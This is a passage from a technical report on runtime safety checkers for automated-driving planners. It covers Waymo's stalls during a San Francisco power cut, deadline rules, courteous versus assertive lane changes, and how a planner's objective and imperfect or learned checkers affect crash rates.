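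Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car may account for several of these stops. According to the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

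A request for confirmation works much like a checker's rejection, because the car stands still until something outside the planner approves, though nothing in these accounts suggests that a checker had rejected the cars' trajectories. Waymo had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

The case also shows a weakness in treating a stop as a safe outcome. A proof about one car can count a standstill in its own lane as safe, but it does not cover hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason on the same evening, or an ambulance that needs the lane. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

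Waymo has since changed its software so that, once the company notifies the fleet of a power cut, the cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This should help in the next power cut, but it also removes a safety precaution, which Waymo presumably judged the cars no longer needed.

### Deadlines for progress

After a night like that, a city might want to ban automated cars from blocking a lane for more than 60 seconds. As with Schneider's limit on waiting times, a checker could detect a violation but could not prevent one by rejecting proposals.

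*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) states that a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can delete or control every action that might break it. A checker cannot stop time from passing, so it cannot enforce a rule that the passage of time alone can break, such as a deadline.

To keep the car within the deadline, the fallback would need a way to move that the checker could show was safe. It would also have to start moving in time. If the deadline is 60 seconds and passing a double-parked van takes 8, the car must pull out by the 52nd second. If the oncoming traffic leaves no gap before then, and the car cannot negotiate one, it must break either the deadline or the safety rule, and any sensible design would miss the deadline. So engineers can guarantee that the car will meet the deadline only if they assume that a gap will appear.

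Some researchers have proved progress for particular manoeuvres. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), a car must cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a given point. The original RSS rules prevent collisions but do not ensure that the car reaches that point. An extension called goal-aware RSS splits the task into steps: adjust speed to fit between two vehicles, change lane, change lane again, and stop. Engineers then work backwards from the last step to find the conditions under which each step can begin.

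*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the logic behind this method. Each proof shows that if the car begins a manoeuvre when a given starting condition holds, it will finish the manoeuvre, reach a given goal by the end, and meet a given safety requirement throughout. If one manoeuvre ends in the starting condition for the next, the two proofs combine into one.

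This proof guarantees progress, but only for a manoeuvre that engineers have specified in advance. The guarantee covers a learned planner only if the planner follows that manoeuvre or the fallback takes over and performs it. If the starting condition never holds, for instance because the traffic is too dense, the proof does not show that the car will ever pull over.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that let emergency officials order automated cars out of an area. The company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave. A company can always send that instruction in time, but a car boxed in by fire engines may be unable to obey it.

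The same rules require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised and for how many minutes. According to the California Assembly, a car stopped in a traffic lane counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes behind a van and then drives on by itself does not count. Most of the long stops during the power cut probably would not have counted either.

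Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking, but only above 5 m/s² and on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² would not appear in these reports, however often it acted.

### Warning the planner before the fallback acts

When a checker can only reject plans, giving the planner the reason for a rejection may help. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design in which a verified obstacle detector supervises a learned driving system and stops the car if that system misses an obstacle. In the new design, the safety layer first sends the planner the constraint it violated, such as the obstacle's position, and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes if it does not.

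The guarantee survives however the planner uses the message, because the new proposal has to pass the same check.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator with an obstacle that the learned system had missed. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake. In another simulator, with a planner that could not receive such messages, the car completed no runs with a similar obstacle. But those runs ended as soon as the car braked to a stop, so the two results are not a fair comparison.

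In the example of the double-parked van, this message could help the planner that tries to pull out in front of the oncoming car. After a rejection, that planner might propose waiting and passing later. The message doesn't help the timid planner, which never receives it because the checker never rejects its proposals.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The earlier design treated every nearby obstacle as if it were in the car's path. When an obstacle stood in the next lane, the car stopped unnecessarily and completed only 1 of 10 runs. With the lane estimate, the safety layer only released the throttle for such an obstacle, and the car completed 7 of 10 runs, again without a collision.

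This makes the checker depend on a learned component, which designers normally avoid. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and they prove that the original guarantee still holds when only the obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the link adds risk. Suppose that a lane fault alone makes the car fail with probability f₁, a missed obstacle does so with probability f₂ if nothing stops it, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability f₃. The probability of failure rises from f₁ to

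f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

For example, with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, it rises from 0.20 to 0.36, compared with 0.60 without any safety layer. In the system they tested, a single network estimated both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so both estimates could well fail together.

The experiments included no other traffic, and the guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move, or at least do not approach. Bansal and colleagues also tested the two links separately, in different simulators. The results show that better communication can avoid some needless stops, but they do not yet show how much it would help on a busy street.

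### Checking whether the trip can still succeed

A checker that tests for more than driving safety can detect the timid planner. Tsai and Hariri's mission-level checker rejects a command if it predicts that the command would leave the car unable to reach its remaining checkpoints and its goal within a limited budget.

In Bouton and colleagues' junction experiment, a waiting car could pass the test forever, because it could always complete the turn later. The budget prevents this because each second of waiting uses some of it up, so the car eventually reaches a definite point at which the checker can reject further waiting.

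The checker has to predict far enough ahead to reject a command in time. When it predicted only one or two steps, the car completed just over half its missions and needed its fallback about 16 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72 per cent and needed the fallback about 5 times. Predicting more than four steps hardly helped. When there were no faults, the checker still rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

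Tsai and Hariri repeated the test with a planner that had learned to drive in a motorway simulator. It completed 28 per cent of its missions without a checker, 25 per cent with a checker for driving safety, and 75 per cent with the mission-level checker. Each version had 36 runs, too few to distinguish the first two figures, but the improvement with the mission-level checker is clear.

The mission-level checker still failed in 30 runs of the main experiment. The fallback acted in all 30 but could not complete the mission. It could only follow the lane and slow down, which does little to help a car reach a checkpoint on the other side of dense traffic. The car also breached the limits for safe driving in 24 of those runs. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs better ways to recover and a new plan for the rest of the mission, which means the fallback would have to do more of the planner's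 job.

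## Courtesy and assertiveness under a checker

A driver moving across dense traffic usually needs someone else to make room. The driver signals, edges towards the next lane and watches the car behind. The driver moves over if that car drops back, or tries the next gap if it closes up.

This is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test for a trajectory, because the gap may not exist yet when the checker has to decide. A checker that requires an existing gap rejects most merges in heavy traffic, and one that assumes other drivers will make room is sometimes wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that lets a car change lanes only if everyone else could carry on exactly as before. They reject it as too cautious for most societies, since a car that followed it would block traffic.

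A checker can still allow negotiation. The car may edge towards the next lane as long as it has a fail-safe trajectory that keeps it out of the other driver's way, and it commits to the lane change only once the gap has opened. But the planner decides whether to edge over, how long to keep trying, and whom to pull out in front of.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a crowd faces a similar difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, pointed out that in complex enough surroundings, existing planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They called this the "freezing robot" problem.

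One cause is that worst-case predictions fill the available space. If a street is 10 metres wide and a pedestrian on each kerb can walk at up to 1.8 m/s, either could reach the middle in 2.8 seconds, so the two might be anywhere across the road. A car that would pass between them after that time fails a worst-case test, even if both are waiting for a bus. Assuming that pedestrians obey traffic rules helps less where they have right of way.

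Better prediction does not solve the whole problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier research that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path, unless its software also modelled cooperation. The same applies to an automated car that needs to merge into a lane of slow cars with 8 metres between them. It might correctly predict that the gaps will stay at 8 metres, judge them too short, and wait. But the prediction is correct only because the car waits, since one of the drivers would probably drop back if it started to merge.

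Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation. A planner can count on cooperation fairly safely, because if it guesses wrong it only has to abandon a merge. This is riskier for a checker, because drivers often refuse to make room, and a guarantee that assumed they would cooperate would then fail. A sensible division is for the planner to expect cooperation and the checker to ensure that the car can cope without it.

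### Sharing responsibility for a safe gap

A checker could also assume that other drivers will do a reasonable share of the work to avoid a collision. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to learn each driver's share from recorded driving.

The method tracks a safety margin between two cars. This margin is the closest the cars would come to each other over the next second if neither changed speed or direction, minus a required minimum distance. The method lets the margin shrink by at most half its current size per second.

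For example, if the margin is 4 metres, it may shrink at up to 2 m/s. If it would shrink at 3 m/s with neither driver reacting, the two cars together must slow the shrinkage by 1 m/s. There are several ways to divide this:

- With an even split, each car contributes 0.5 m/s.
- With a learned split, the shares depend on the situation. The car behind might contribute 0.9 and the car in front 0.1.
- In the worst case, the automated car gets no help and must also cancel out anything the other car might do. If the other car could make the margin shrink by a further 2 m/s, the automated car must contribute 3.

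Cosner and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if everyone contributes their share and the shares add up to at least the total needed. With an even or learned split, the proof no longer applies if the other driver contributes less than their share.

A neural network trained on driving recorded in Boston's Seaport district assigned a car more responsibility for a vehicle in front of it than for one behind. It also made a car stopped at a junction responsible for staying out of the way of a car already crossing.

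They then compared the three constraints in 120 ten-second simulations based on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. The planner imitated human drivers, but the researchers added 1 m/s² to its acceleration to make its proposals irresponsible. Their software changed each proposal as little as it could to meet the constraint, unlike a checker that only accepts or rejects.

| Measure | Worst case | Even split | Learned split |
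|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that broke the constraint | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

With the learned split, the car went about 6 per cent further than with the worst-case constraint and had no more safety violations. With the even split, it went slightly further still but had three times as many violations. If the violation percentages are shares of simulations, the learned split had one violation and the even split had three, which is too few to show that the learned split is safer.

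The first row is stronger evidence. The human drivers broke the worst-case constraint 44 per cent of the time, so a checker that enforced it would reject much ordinary driving. The car also left the road more often under the constraint, perhaps because it swerved away from cars that posed no real threat, similar to the freezing robot's unnecessary manoeuvres.

The experiment left out pedestrians, and the software could relax a constraint when no action satisfied it. So even the worst-case version did not offer a strict guarantee.

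### A cut-in that is safe but rude

The opposite failure occurs when a trajectory passes every check and still annoys the driver behind. Imagine an automated car that moves into a faster lane at 12 m/s (43 km/h) while a driver in that lane approaches from behind at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The checker applies the RSS distance formula to that driver, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, and emergency braking of 8 m/s² for both cars. The required gap is

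20 + 1 + 22² / 16 − 12² / 16 = 42.25 metres.

If the automated car enters the lane exactly 42.25 metres ahead, the cut-in passes.

How rude this is depends on what the automated car does next. If it stays at 12 m/s, the driver behind must slow by 8 m/s. The gap shrinks to about 34 metres during a one-second reaction. To settle 20 metres behind, a normal following distance at the new speed, the driver must then brake for three and a half seconds at about 2.2 m/s², just below Cao and colleagues' threshold for hard braking.

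If the automated car instead accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 20 m/s in four seconds. Even if the driver behind does not slow down, the gap never falls below 26 metres. That is slightly closer than is comfortable, but most drivers would only ease off the accelerator. The automated car could also let the driver pass first, which would take six or seven seconds.

| What the automated car does | Effect on the driver behind | Checker |
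|---|---|---|
| Cuts in and stays at 12 m/s | Has to brake almost hard | Accepts |
| Cuts in and speeds up to 20 m/s | Eases off briefly | Accepts |
| Waits and merges behind | None | Accepts |

Requiring a longer gap would not solve this. If the checker's minimum were 45 metres, it would reject both the considerate cut-in and the rude one, because both begin with the same gap. The planner's objective has to give some weight to the driver behind.

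People are not always considerate towards automated cars either. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) examined cut-ins in Waymo's recordings from San Francisco, Phoenix and other American cities. People accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres when cutting in front of the automated car, about 2 metres less than in front of human drivers. The gap was under 10 metres in 68.0 per cent of cut-ins on the automated car and 51.8 per cent of those on human drivers.

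These cut-ins happened at around 52 km/h. If both cars are at that speed, RSS requires a gap of about 25 metres, even when it assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency. A car that followed RSS would therefore have to fall back after nearly every cut-in, which could make room for the next. The paper warns that the direction of causation is unclear, because the larger gaps left by the automated car may make short cut-ins possible.

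### Assertive and aggressive driving in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to permit what they call agile driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse and delay other drivers. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) examined how RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving. They translated several of RSS's rules into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions.

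In this version, a car is obliged not to cut in recklessly, but it is only permitted to be assertive. A car that needs to change lanes may do something other than wait to be given right of way, but it doesn't have to, so a checker that enforces the obligations will never make a timid planner use that permission.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a similar gap in the rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken". If four cars arrive at a junction and each waits for the others, every car obeys the rule but none moves. They therefore add a second obligation, that the group must give right of way to one of its members. A checker in a single car cannot enforce this obligation.

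They also object to how RSS assigns responsibility. Its vehicle-by-vehicle comparison ignores collisions between two other vehicles. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly for no good reason may make the car behind it brake too, until a third car hits the second. In their logic, knowingly failing to refrain from helping to cause an accident is equivalent to helping to cause it. They conclude that RSS allows a car to help cause other people's accidents.

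RSS may also blame a driver for being helpful. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025), RSS holds whoever departs from the proper response responsible for a collision, without explicitly considering what caused it. For example, a car gets slightly too close to the vehicle ahead, and RSS requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more. A lorry is close behind, so the car brakes at only 3 m/s² to give the lorry driver more room. If the vehicle ahead then stops suddenly and the car bumps into it, RSS blames the car, even if braking harder would have led to a worse crash with the lorry.

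George and colleagues propose to measure how one road user's action changes the options of another. They count the accelerations, in any direction, that the other could choose without a collision, and compare this with the number available if the first had behaved as expected:

(options under expected behaviour − options under actual behaviour) / options under expected behaviour.

The score is positive if the action was assertive and negative if it was courteous. If the lorry driver would have had 40 safe options after the required braking and has 50 after the gentler braking, the score is (40 − 50) / 40 = −0.25, so the car was courteous.

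The result depends on what counts as expected behaviour. If the car was expected to keep a steady speed, the same gentle braking would probably leave the lorry driver with fewer options than expected, and so count as assertive. The formula makes courtesy measurable, but people still have to decide how drivers should treat one another.

### Planners that count other people's inconvenience

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) built courtesy into the planner's objective. They had noticed that newer planners, which predict how people will react to the car, were starting to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. Older planners kept out of everyone's way, so it mattered less that their objectives covered only the car's own safety, speed and comfort. Once a planner can predict that a driver will brake to avoid a collision, a selfish objective rewards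 cutting in.

Their planner minimises

own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the comparison case).

The weight λ sets how much the other driver's inconvenience counts. The car is penalised for making that driver worse off than in the comparison case, but not rewarded for making them better off. Without a comparison case, it would also be penalised for delays it had not caused.

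Sun and colleagues tried three comparison cases: the automated car is absent, it does all it can to help, or it carries on as before. The choice sometimes changed who went first. In one simulation, a person wanted to turn right in front of the automated car. The automated car slowed down and let the person go with either of the first two comparisons, but went first with the third, because in that case the person would have had to wait anyway.

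Another simulation closely resembled the case of the double-parked van. With a selfish objective, the automated car pulled out and forced the oncoming human driver to brake. With the courtesy term, it waited until the driver had passed. When the researchers added a third car behind the automated one and gave courtesy a high weight, the automated car reversed to block the third car from getting in the human driver's way. This helped one driver by obstructing another, and Sun and colleagues admit that it may not be practical on real roads.

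Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted two objectives to 100 of these, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used each to plan the other 53. The trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers did and left more room for the driver behind. People therefore seem to give some weight to others' inconvenience, at least when changing lanes. But Sun and colleagues doubt that developers should simply copy the human weight, since people may want automated cars to behave differently from human drivers. They suggest that a car with no passengers could be more courteous than a human driver.

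*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead measures inconvenience by comparing what the other driver will probably do with what that driver would probably have done without the automated car there, and gives the highest reward when the two are the same. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the squared difference between the following driver's speed and the speed limit. If the limit in the cut-in example is 20 m/s, the penalty per time step is 64 for holding the driver behind at 12 m/s, but only 4 at 18 m/s. This measure is easy to calculate, but it also penalises the automated car when a queue further ahead is holding everyone up.

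All of these measures let the planner weigh a small inconvenience to one person against a large benefit to another, which a pass/fail test cannot do. They also depend on predicting how people will react. If the prediction is wrong, the car may drive discourteously, but a checker that does not rely on the prediction can still prevent a collision.

### Timid and assertive robotaxis

Robotaxi passengers have complained about both too little and too much assertiveness. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users said the cars did not follow human social norms, and one described hesitation that kept the car from moving forward. The users expected the cars to understand unwritten etiquette as well as traffic rules.

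Waymo's cars used to be known for their caution. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, spoke to a regular passenger who once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Bindley recalled in a WUKY interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that a Waymo reaching a four-way stop at the same time as another car would always let the other car go first.

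Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A car should not cross a double yellow line, but it should not obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past, as a human driver would. A checker that treated the line as an absolute limit would prevent this. Its designers would have to add an exception and decide how long the car must be stuck before the exception applies.

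Reactions to the change were mixed. The passenger who had been stuck now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation, though she finds they sometimes pass other cars very closely. Another Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He was already out of its path, so a collision test could easily accept that trajectory. Another resident did not want to wait behind a Waymo that came to a complete stop on an empty street, but did not entirely trust it to judge when a rolling stop would be safe. These anecdotes can't show how common each view is. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have, but that figure does not measure how often its cars startle people.

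Assertiveness can also go wrong when a gap is open but drivers are not meant to enter it. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a motorway so that workers could clear debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a driverless Waymo that edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and rejoined the queue after officers closed the gap. The opening may well have been wide enough for the car to pass without touching anyone, but the human drivers understood that the police wanted them to wait. California banned Waymo from its motorways that month after a string of incidents. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company then suspended motorway driving nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic.

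## How the planner's objective affects crashes when the checker is imperfect

Even a malicious planner can't make the car unsafe as long as the checker's assumptions hold. Those assumptions sometimes fail on real roads, and the car may then drive a dangerous trajectory if the planner proposes one. With the same checker, a planner that rarely proposes dangerous trajectories will crash less often.

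### The crash rate with a checker

Suppose a planner makes u unsafe proposals per mile, meaning proposals that would end in a crash if the car drove them, and the checker misses a share m of these. Suppose also that the checker intervenes v times per mile, and that a share c of the interventions cause a crash themselves, for instance because the car brakes hard and the driver behind cannot stop. The crash rate per mile is then roughly

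u × m + v × c.

A run of similar proposals should count as one proposal. A planner may propose pulling out in front of an oncoming car ten times in a second, but the checker will probably treat all ten proposals alike, because whatever hides the car in one cycle still hides it in the next.

Suppose the developer's target is at most one crash per 500,000 miles. If the checker misses 1 per cent of unsafe proposals and interventions never cause crashes, the planner can make up to one unsafe proposal per 5,000 miles and still meet the target. The table shows how this limit changes with the share of unsafe proposals the checker misses.

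| Share of unsafe proposals missed | Unsafe proposals allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | One per 500 miles |
| 1% | One per 5,000 miles |
| 5% | One per 25,000 miles |
| 100% (no checker) | One per 500,000 miles |

In *SafetyNet*'s simulations, the car still had about 5 per cent as many collisions with the checker as without it, which roughly matches the third row.

The checker's interventions can cause some of the crashes that the target allows. If a cautious checker intervenes every 10 miles and one intervention in 100,000 causes a crash, interventions cause one crash per million miles, which is half the target. If the checker also misses 1 per cent of unsafe proposals, the planner can make only one unsafe proposal per 10,000 miles without exceeding the target.

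The planner's objective affects u directly. Ye and colleagues' planner lost nearly six times as many points for at-fault collisions when they trained it with the "Run" reward as with the "Walk" reward. If a checker missed the same share of both planners' unsafe proposals, the car with the Run planner would probably crash several times as often. The objective therefore affects safety unless the checker catches every unsafe proposal, and even then it affects how often the checker has to intervene.

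### Obstacles that the checker does not detect

The checker can reject a trajectory that runs into an obstacle only if it has detected the obstacle. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that failures to detect obstacles recur in real collisions involving automated driving. It notes that neural networks often detect and classify objects in a single task. Trouble classifying an object can then cause an error in detecting it, even though a car needs to avoid a solid object whatever it is.

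A second copy of the same detector would have the same faults, as did the copied control programs that Simplex replaced. A checker that takes its list of obstacles from the planner's detector also shares that detector's faults. If the detector misses a parked trailer, the planner may propose to drive through it, and the checker will find nothing in the way.

Even a small number of shared faults can cause most of the crashes. Suppose the planner makes one unsafe proposal per 5,000 miles, and a fifth of these proposals come from obstacles that neither component detects. If the checker misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, it misses 20.8 per cent overall. The car then crashes about once every 24,000 miles, instead of once every 500,000 if the checker missed only 1 per cent of all unsafe proposals.

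Bansal and colleagues therefore give the safety layer a different way of detecting obstacles, a conventional algorithm that groups lidar readings into objects. Earlier work had established the conditions under which the algorithm is reliable, and the safety layer must monitor whether they hold and respond if they don't. This deals with faults in the planner's software, but heavy rain or a dirty sensor could still affect both detectors.

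A designer can also undermine a separate checker by letting the planner overrule it, perhaps because simple checkers leave wide margins and may reject an alley that the car would fit through. The checker then can't stop the car from entering an alley that the planner has wrongly classified as safe.

### People who move faster than expected

The checker also relies on assumed limits on how other road users move, including people hidden from the car's sensors. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the American road safety agency, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

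A simple calculation shows how much the assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian matters. Imagine a child behind a parked car who has to cover 2 metres to reach an automated car's path. The automated car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 8 m/s². The checker wants the car either to pass before the child gets there or to stop short. If the child takes t seconds, and we ignore the car's length, the highest speed that allows this is

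2 × 8 × (t − 0.3) metres per second.

For a child walking at 1.8 m/s, t is 1.1 seconds and the car may drive at up to about 13 m/s (47 km/h). For a child running at 4 m/s, t is 0.5 seconds and the limit drops to 3.2 m/s (less than 12 km/h).

An automated car would crawl through most cities if its checker had to allow for a child running out from behind every parked car. But if the checker allowed only for walking children, it would accept 47 km/h outside a school at drop-off time. Whether the car slows down anyway, as a careful driver would, then depends on the planner's objective. If a child does run out, a planner whose objective favors slowing down near schools may prevent an injury that the checker would not have.

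### Forced lane changes and fallbacks that fail

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested what happens when other drivers behave much worse than usual. In their simulations, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way in when the automated car came near. Each run lasted up to 40 seconds. The software got every vehicle's exact position from the simulator, so there were no detection errors.

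One system had a basic checker, which went through the planner's possible actions from best to worst and accepted the first one that kept safe distances. A second system added better handling of lanes. Among other changes, it counted a vehicle near the line between two lanes as relevant to both. The third was the paper's full system. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision, first in ordinary traffic and then with forced lane changes.

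| Task | Basic checker | Better lane handling | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on two lanes | 100%, then 38.0% | 100%, then 87.5% | 100%, then 92.9% |
| Merging | 100%, then 89.7% | 100%, then 88.5% | 100%, then 95.4% |
| Exiting | 99.7%, then 66.6% | 99.4%, then 85.8% | 100%, then 92.7% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, all three systems had perfect records. A developer who tested only there would have had no reason to prefer the second system to the first, although the first crashed in most runs once other drivers forced their way in. The better lane handling made no difference to merging. On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4 per cent of runs with forced lane changes.

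The fallback may cause some of these collisions. Yan and colleagues' safety test always permits at least one action, which is to keep the current speed if the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is not free. This may be the least bad option, but it can still end in a crash if a car has just cut in and is braking.

The proof for fail-safe trajectories assumes that other road users stay within stated limits. If one of them does not, the proof no longer applies, and the car may end up in a state with no safe action left. A planner whose objective favors driving in tight gaps will reach such states more often than one that keeps its distance.

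### Driving close to the limit

In the formula u × m, m can depend on the planner as well as the checker, because most checkers are worse at detecting slightly unsafe trajectories than very unsafe ones.

Suppose a checker requires a gap of 36.3 metres, the RSS distance at 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², and its distance measurements have a standard error of 1 metre. If the true gap is 32 metres, the checker will accept it by mistake less than once in 100,000 measurements. If the true gap is 35 metres, it will do so about once in ten. Accepting the 35-metre gap is less dangerous, because the car would crash only if the driver ahead braked nearly as hard as the formula allows for. But a planner that always keeps the shortest gap the checker will accept creates many more chances for this mistake.

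A second example shows the effect on the crash rate. Suppose a checker misses 0.5 per cent of blatantly unsafe proposals and 5.5 per cent of borderline ones, and that both kinds end in a crash if the car drives them. The first planner's unsafe proposals are 90 per cent blatant and 10 per cent borderline, so the checker misses

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

The second planner makes just as many unsafe proposals, but 90 per cent of them are borderline. The checker now misses 5 per cent, and the car crashes five times as often.

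A reward for progress can produce the second planner, since shorter gaps and later braking usually save time. The checker does little to discourage this. As *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* points out, most shields of this type are designed to interfere as little as possible, so they act only when the planner is about to do something unsafe. In Pek and Althoff's BMW experiment, the malicious planner got within one emergency stop of the dummy before the fail-safe trajectory took over. This was safe because the checker's measurements were right.

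Letting the planner submit a list of trajectories creates another risk. Suppose it ranks ten unsafe trajectories above every safe one, and the checker has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. In practice the checker's errors would be correlated, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a planner with a bad enough objective effectively searches for unsafe trajectories that the checker will miss.

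If the checker's assumptions always hold, manufacturers can replace the planner at any time without giving up safety. If the checker is imperfect, a new planner can change both the number of unsafe proposals and the share that the checker misses, so the developer has to measure both again.

### Planners trained with a checker in place

Developers can train a planner with the checker already running, which prevents most crashes during training. But the planner may come to rely on the checker.

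*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this could happen, though in small grid worlds rather than traffic. A shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses one. In one task, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The paper presents the shield as beneficial because the agent can concentrate on the task instead of learning by trial and error to avoid the opponent. But an agent that has never had to learn this may be unable to avoid the opponent if the shield fails.

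Yan and colleagues' training method has a similar feature. Their system contains up to 11 neural networks. The first proposes an action, and if the safety test rejects it, another proposes a different one. The result becomes training data only for the network whose action the car carried out. The first network therefore gets no example showing that its rejected action was bad, and may well propose it again.

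Yan and colleagues also removed the layer of networks that applies the safety test, and the share of two-lane runs without a collision fell from 92.9 to 38.8 per cent under forced lane changes. This is better evidence that the layer is useful than that the planner learned to rely on it, because they had also trained that version without the layer. To measure reliance, a researcher would have to train a planner with the checker, switch the checker off in simulation, and compare the crashes with those of a planner trained without it.

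Developers can discourage the planner from relying on the checker by deducting points for each intervention during training, so that the planner learns to avoid proposals the checker would reject. But if the deduction is too large, the planner may learn to stay parked, as Bouton and colleagues' planner did when they raised the collision penalty.

### Learned checkers

Some checkers, including Waymo's, are partly or wholly learned. A learned checker may handle situations that are hard to describe in formulas, but its developers can't verify it the way they would verify ordinary software.

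In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested a learned safety filter, a neural network that overrode a simulated wheeled robot's controls when they appeared unsafe. The robot stayed safe in only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs. They explain that developers usually enforce the safety conditions of such filters only at sampled states, so the conditions may fail between those states.

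The robot was not a car, and other learned filters may do much better, so the figure is weak evidence about m for a learned checker on the road. But cars have the same underlying problem, because no set of samples covers every traffic situation.

Testing may not reveal how often a learned component fails either. In another of Nath and colleagues' experiments, a simulated quadcopter (a four-rotor drone) followed a path past an obstacle. A million random simulations produced seven collisions. At that rate, a developer who ran 100,000 simulations would have about an even chance of seeing no collisions.

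Their remedy is to verify a small network instead of a large one. Current tools can verify networks of a few hundred neurons, whereas planners often have millions. The method has three steps:

1. The large planner generates trajectories in advance, and a small network learns to keep the robot on them.
2. For each trajectory, a verification tool calculates everywhere the robot could go, allowing for a range of starting points and disturbances. If the robot always avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal, the trajectory goes into a library.
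3. When the robot is running, it follows whichever library trajectory is closest to the planner's latest proposal.

This guarantees safety and arrival at the goal for every starting point in the range. But the calculation took about 50 to 100 seconds for the wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a quadcopter moving in three dimensions. The obstacles were also stationary, whereas traffic on a busy street would change long before the calculation finished.

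Another weakness is that most shields rely on their designers knowing how the surroundings will behave, which they seldom do in practice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the relevant probabilities from data and then uses the worst values still consistent with the data.

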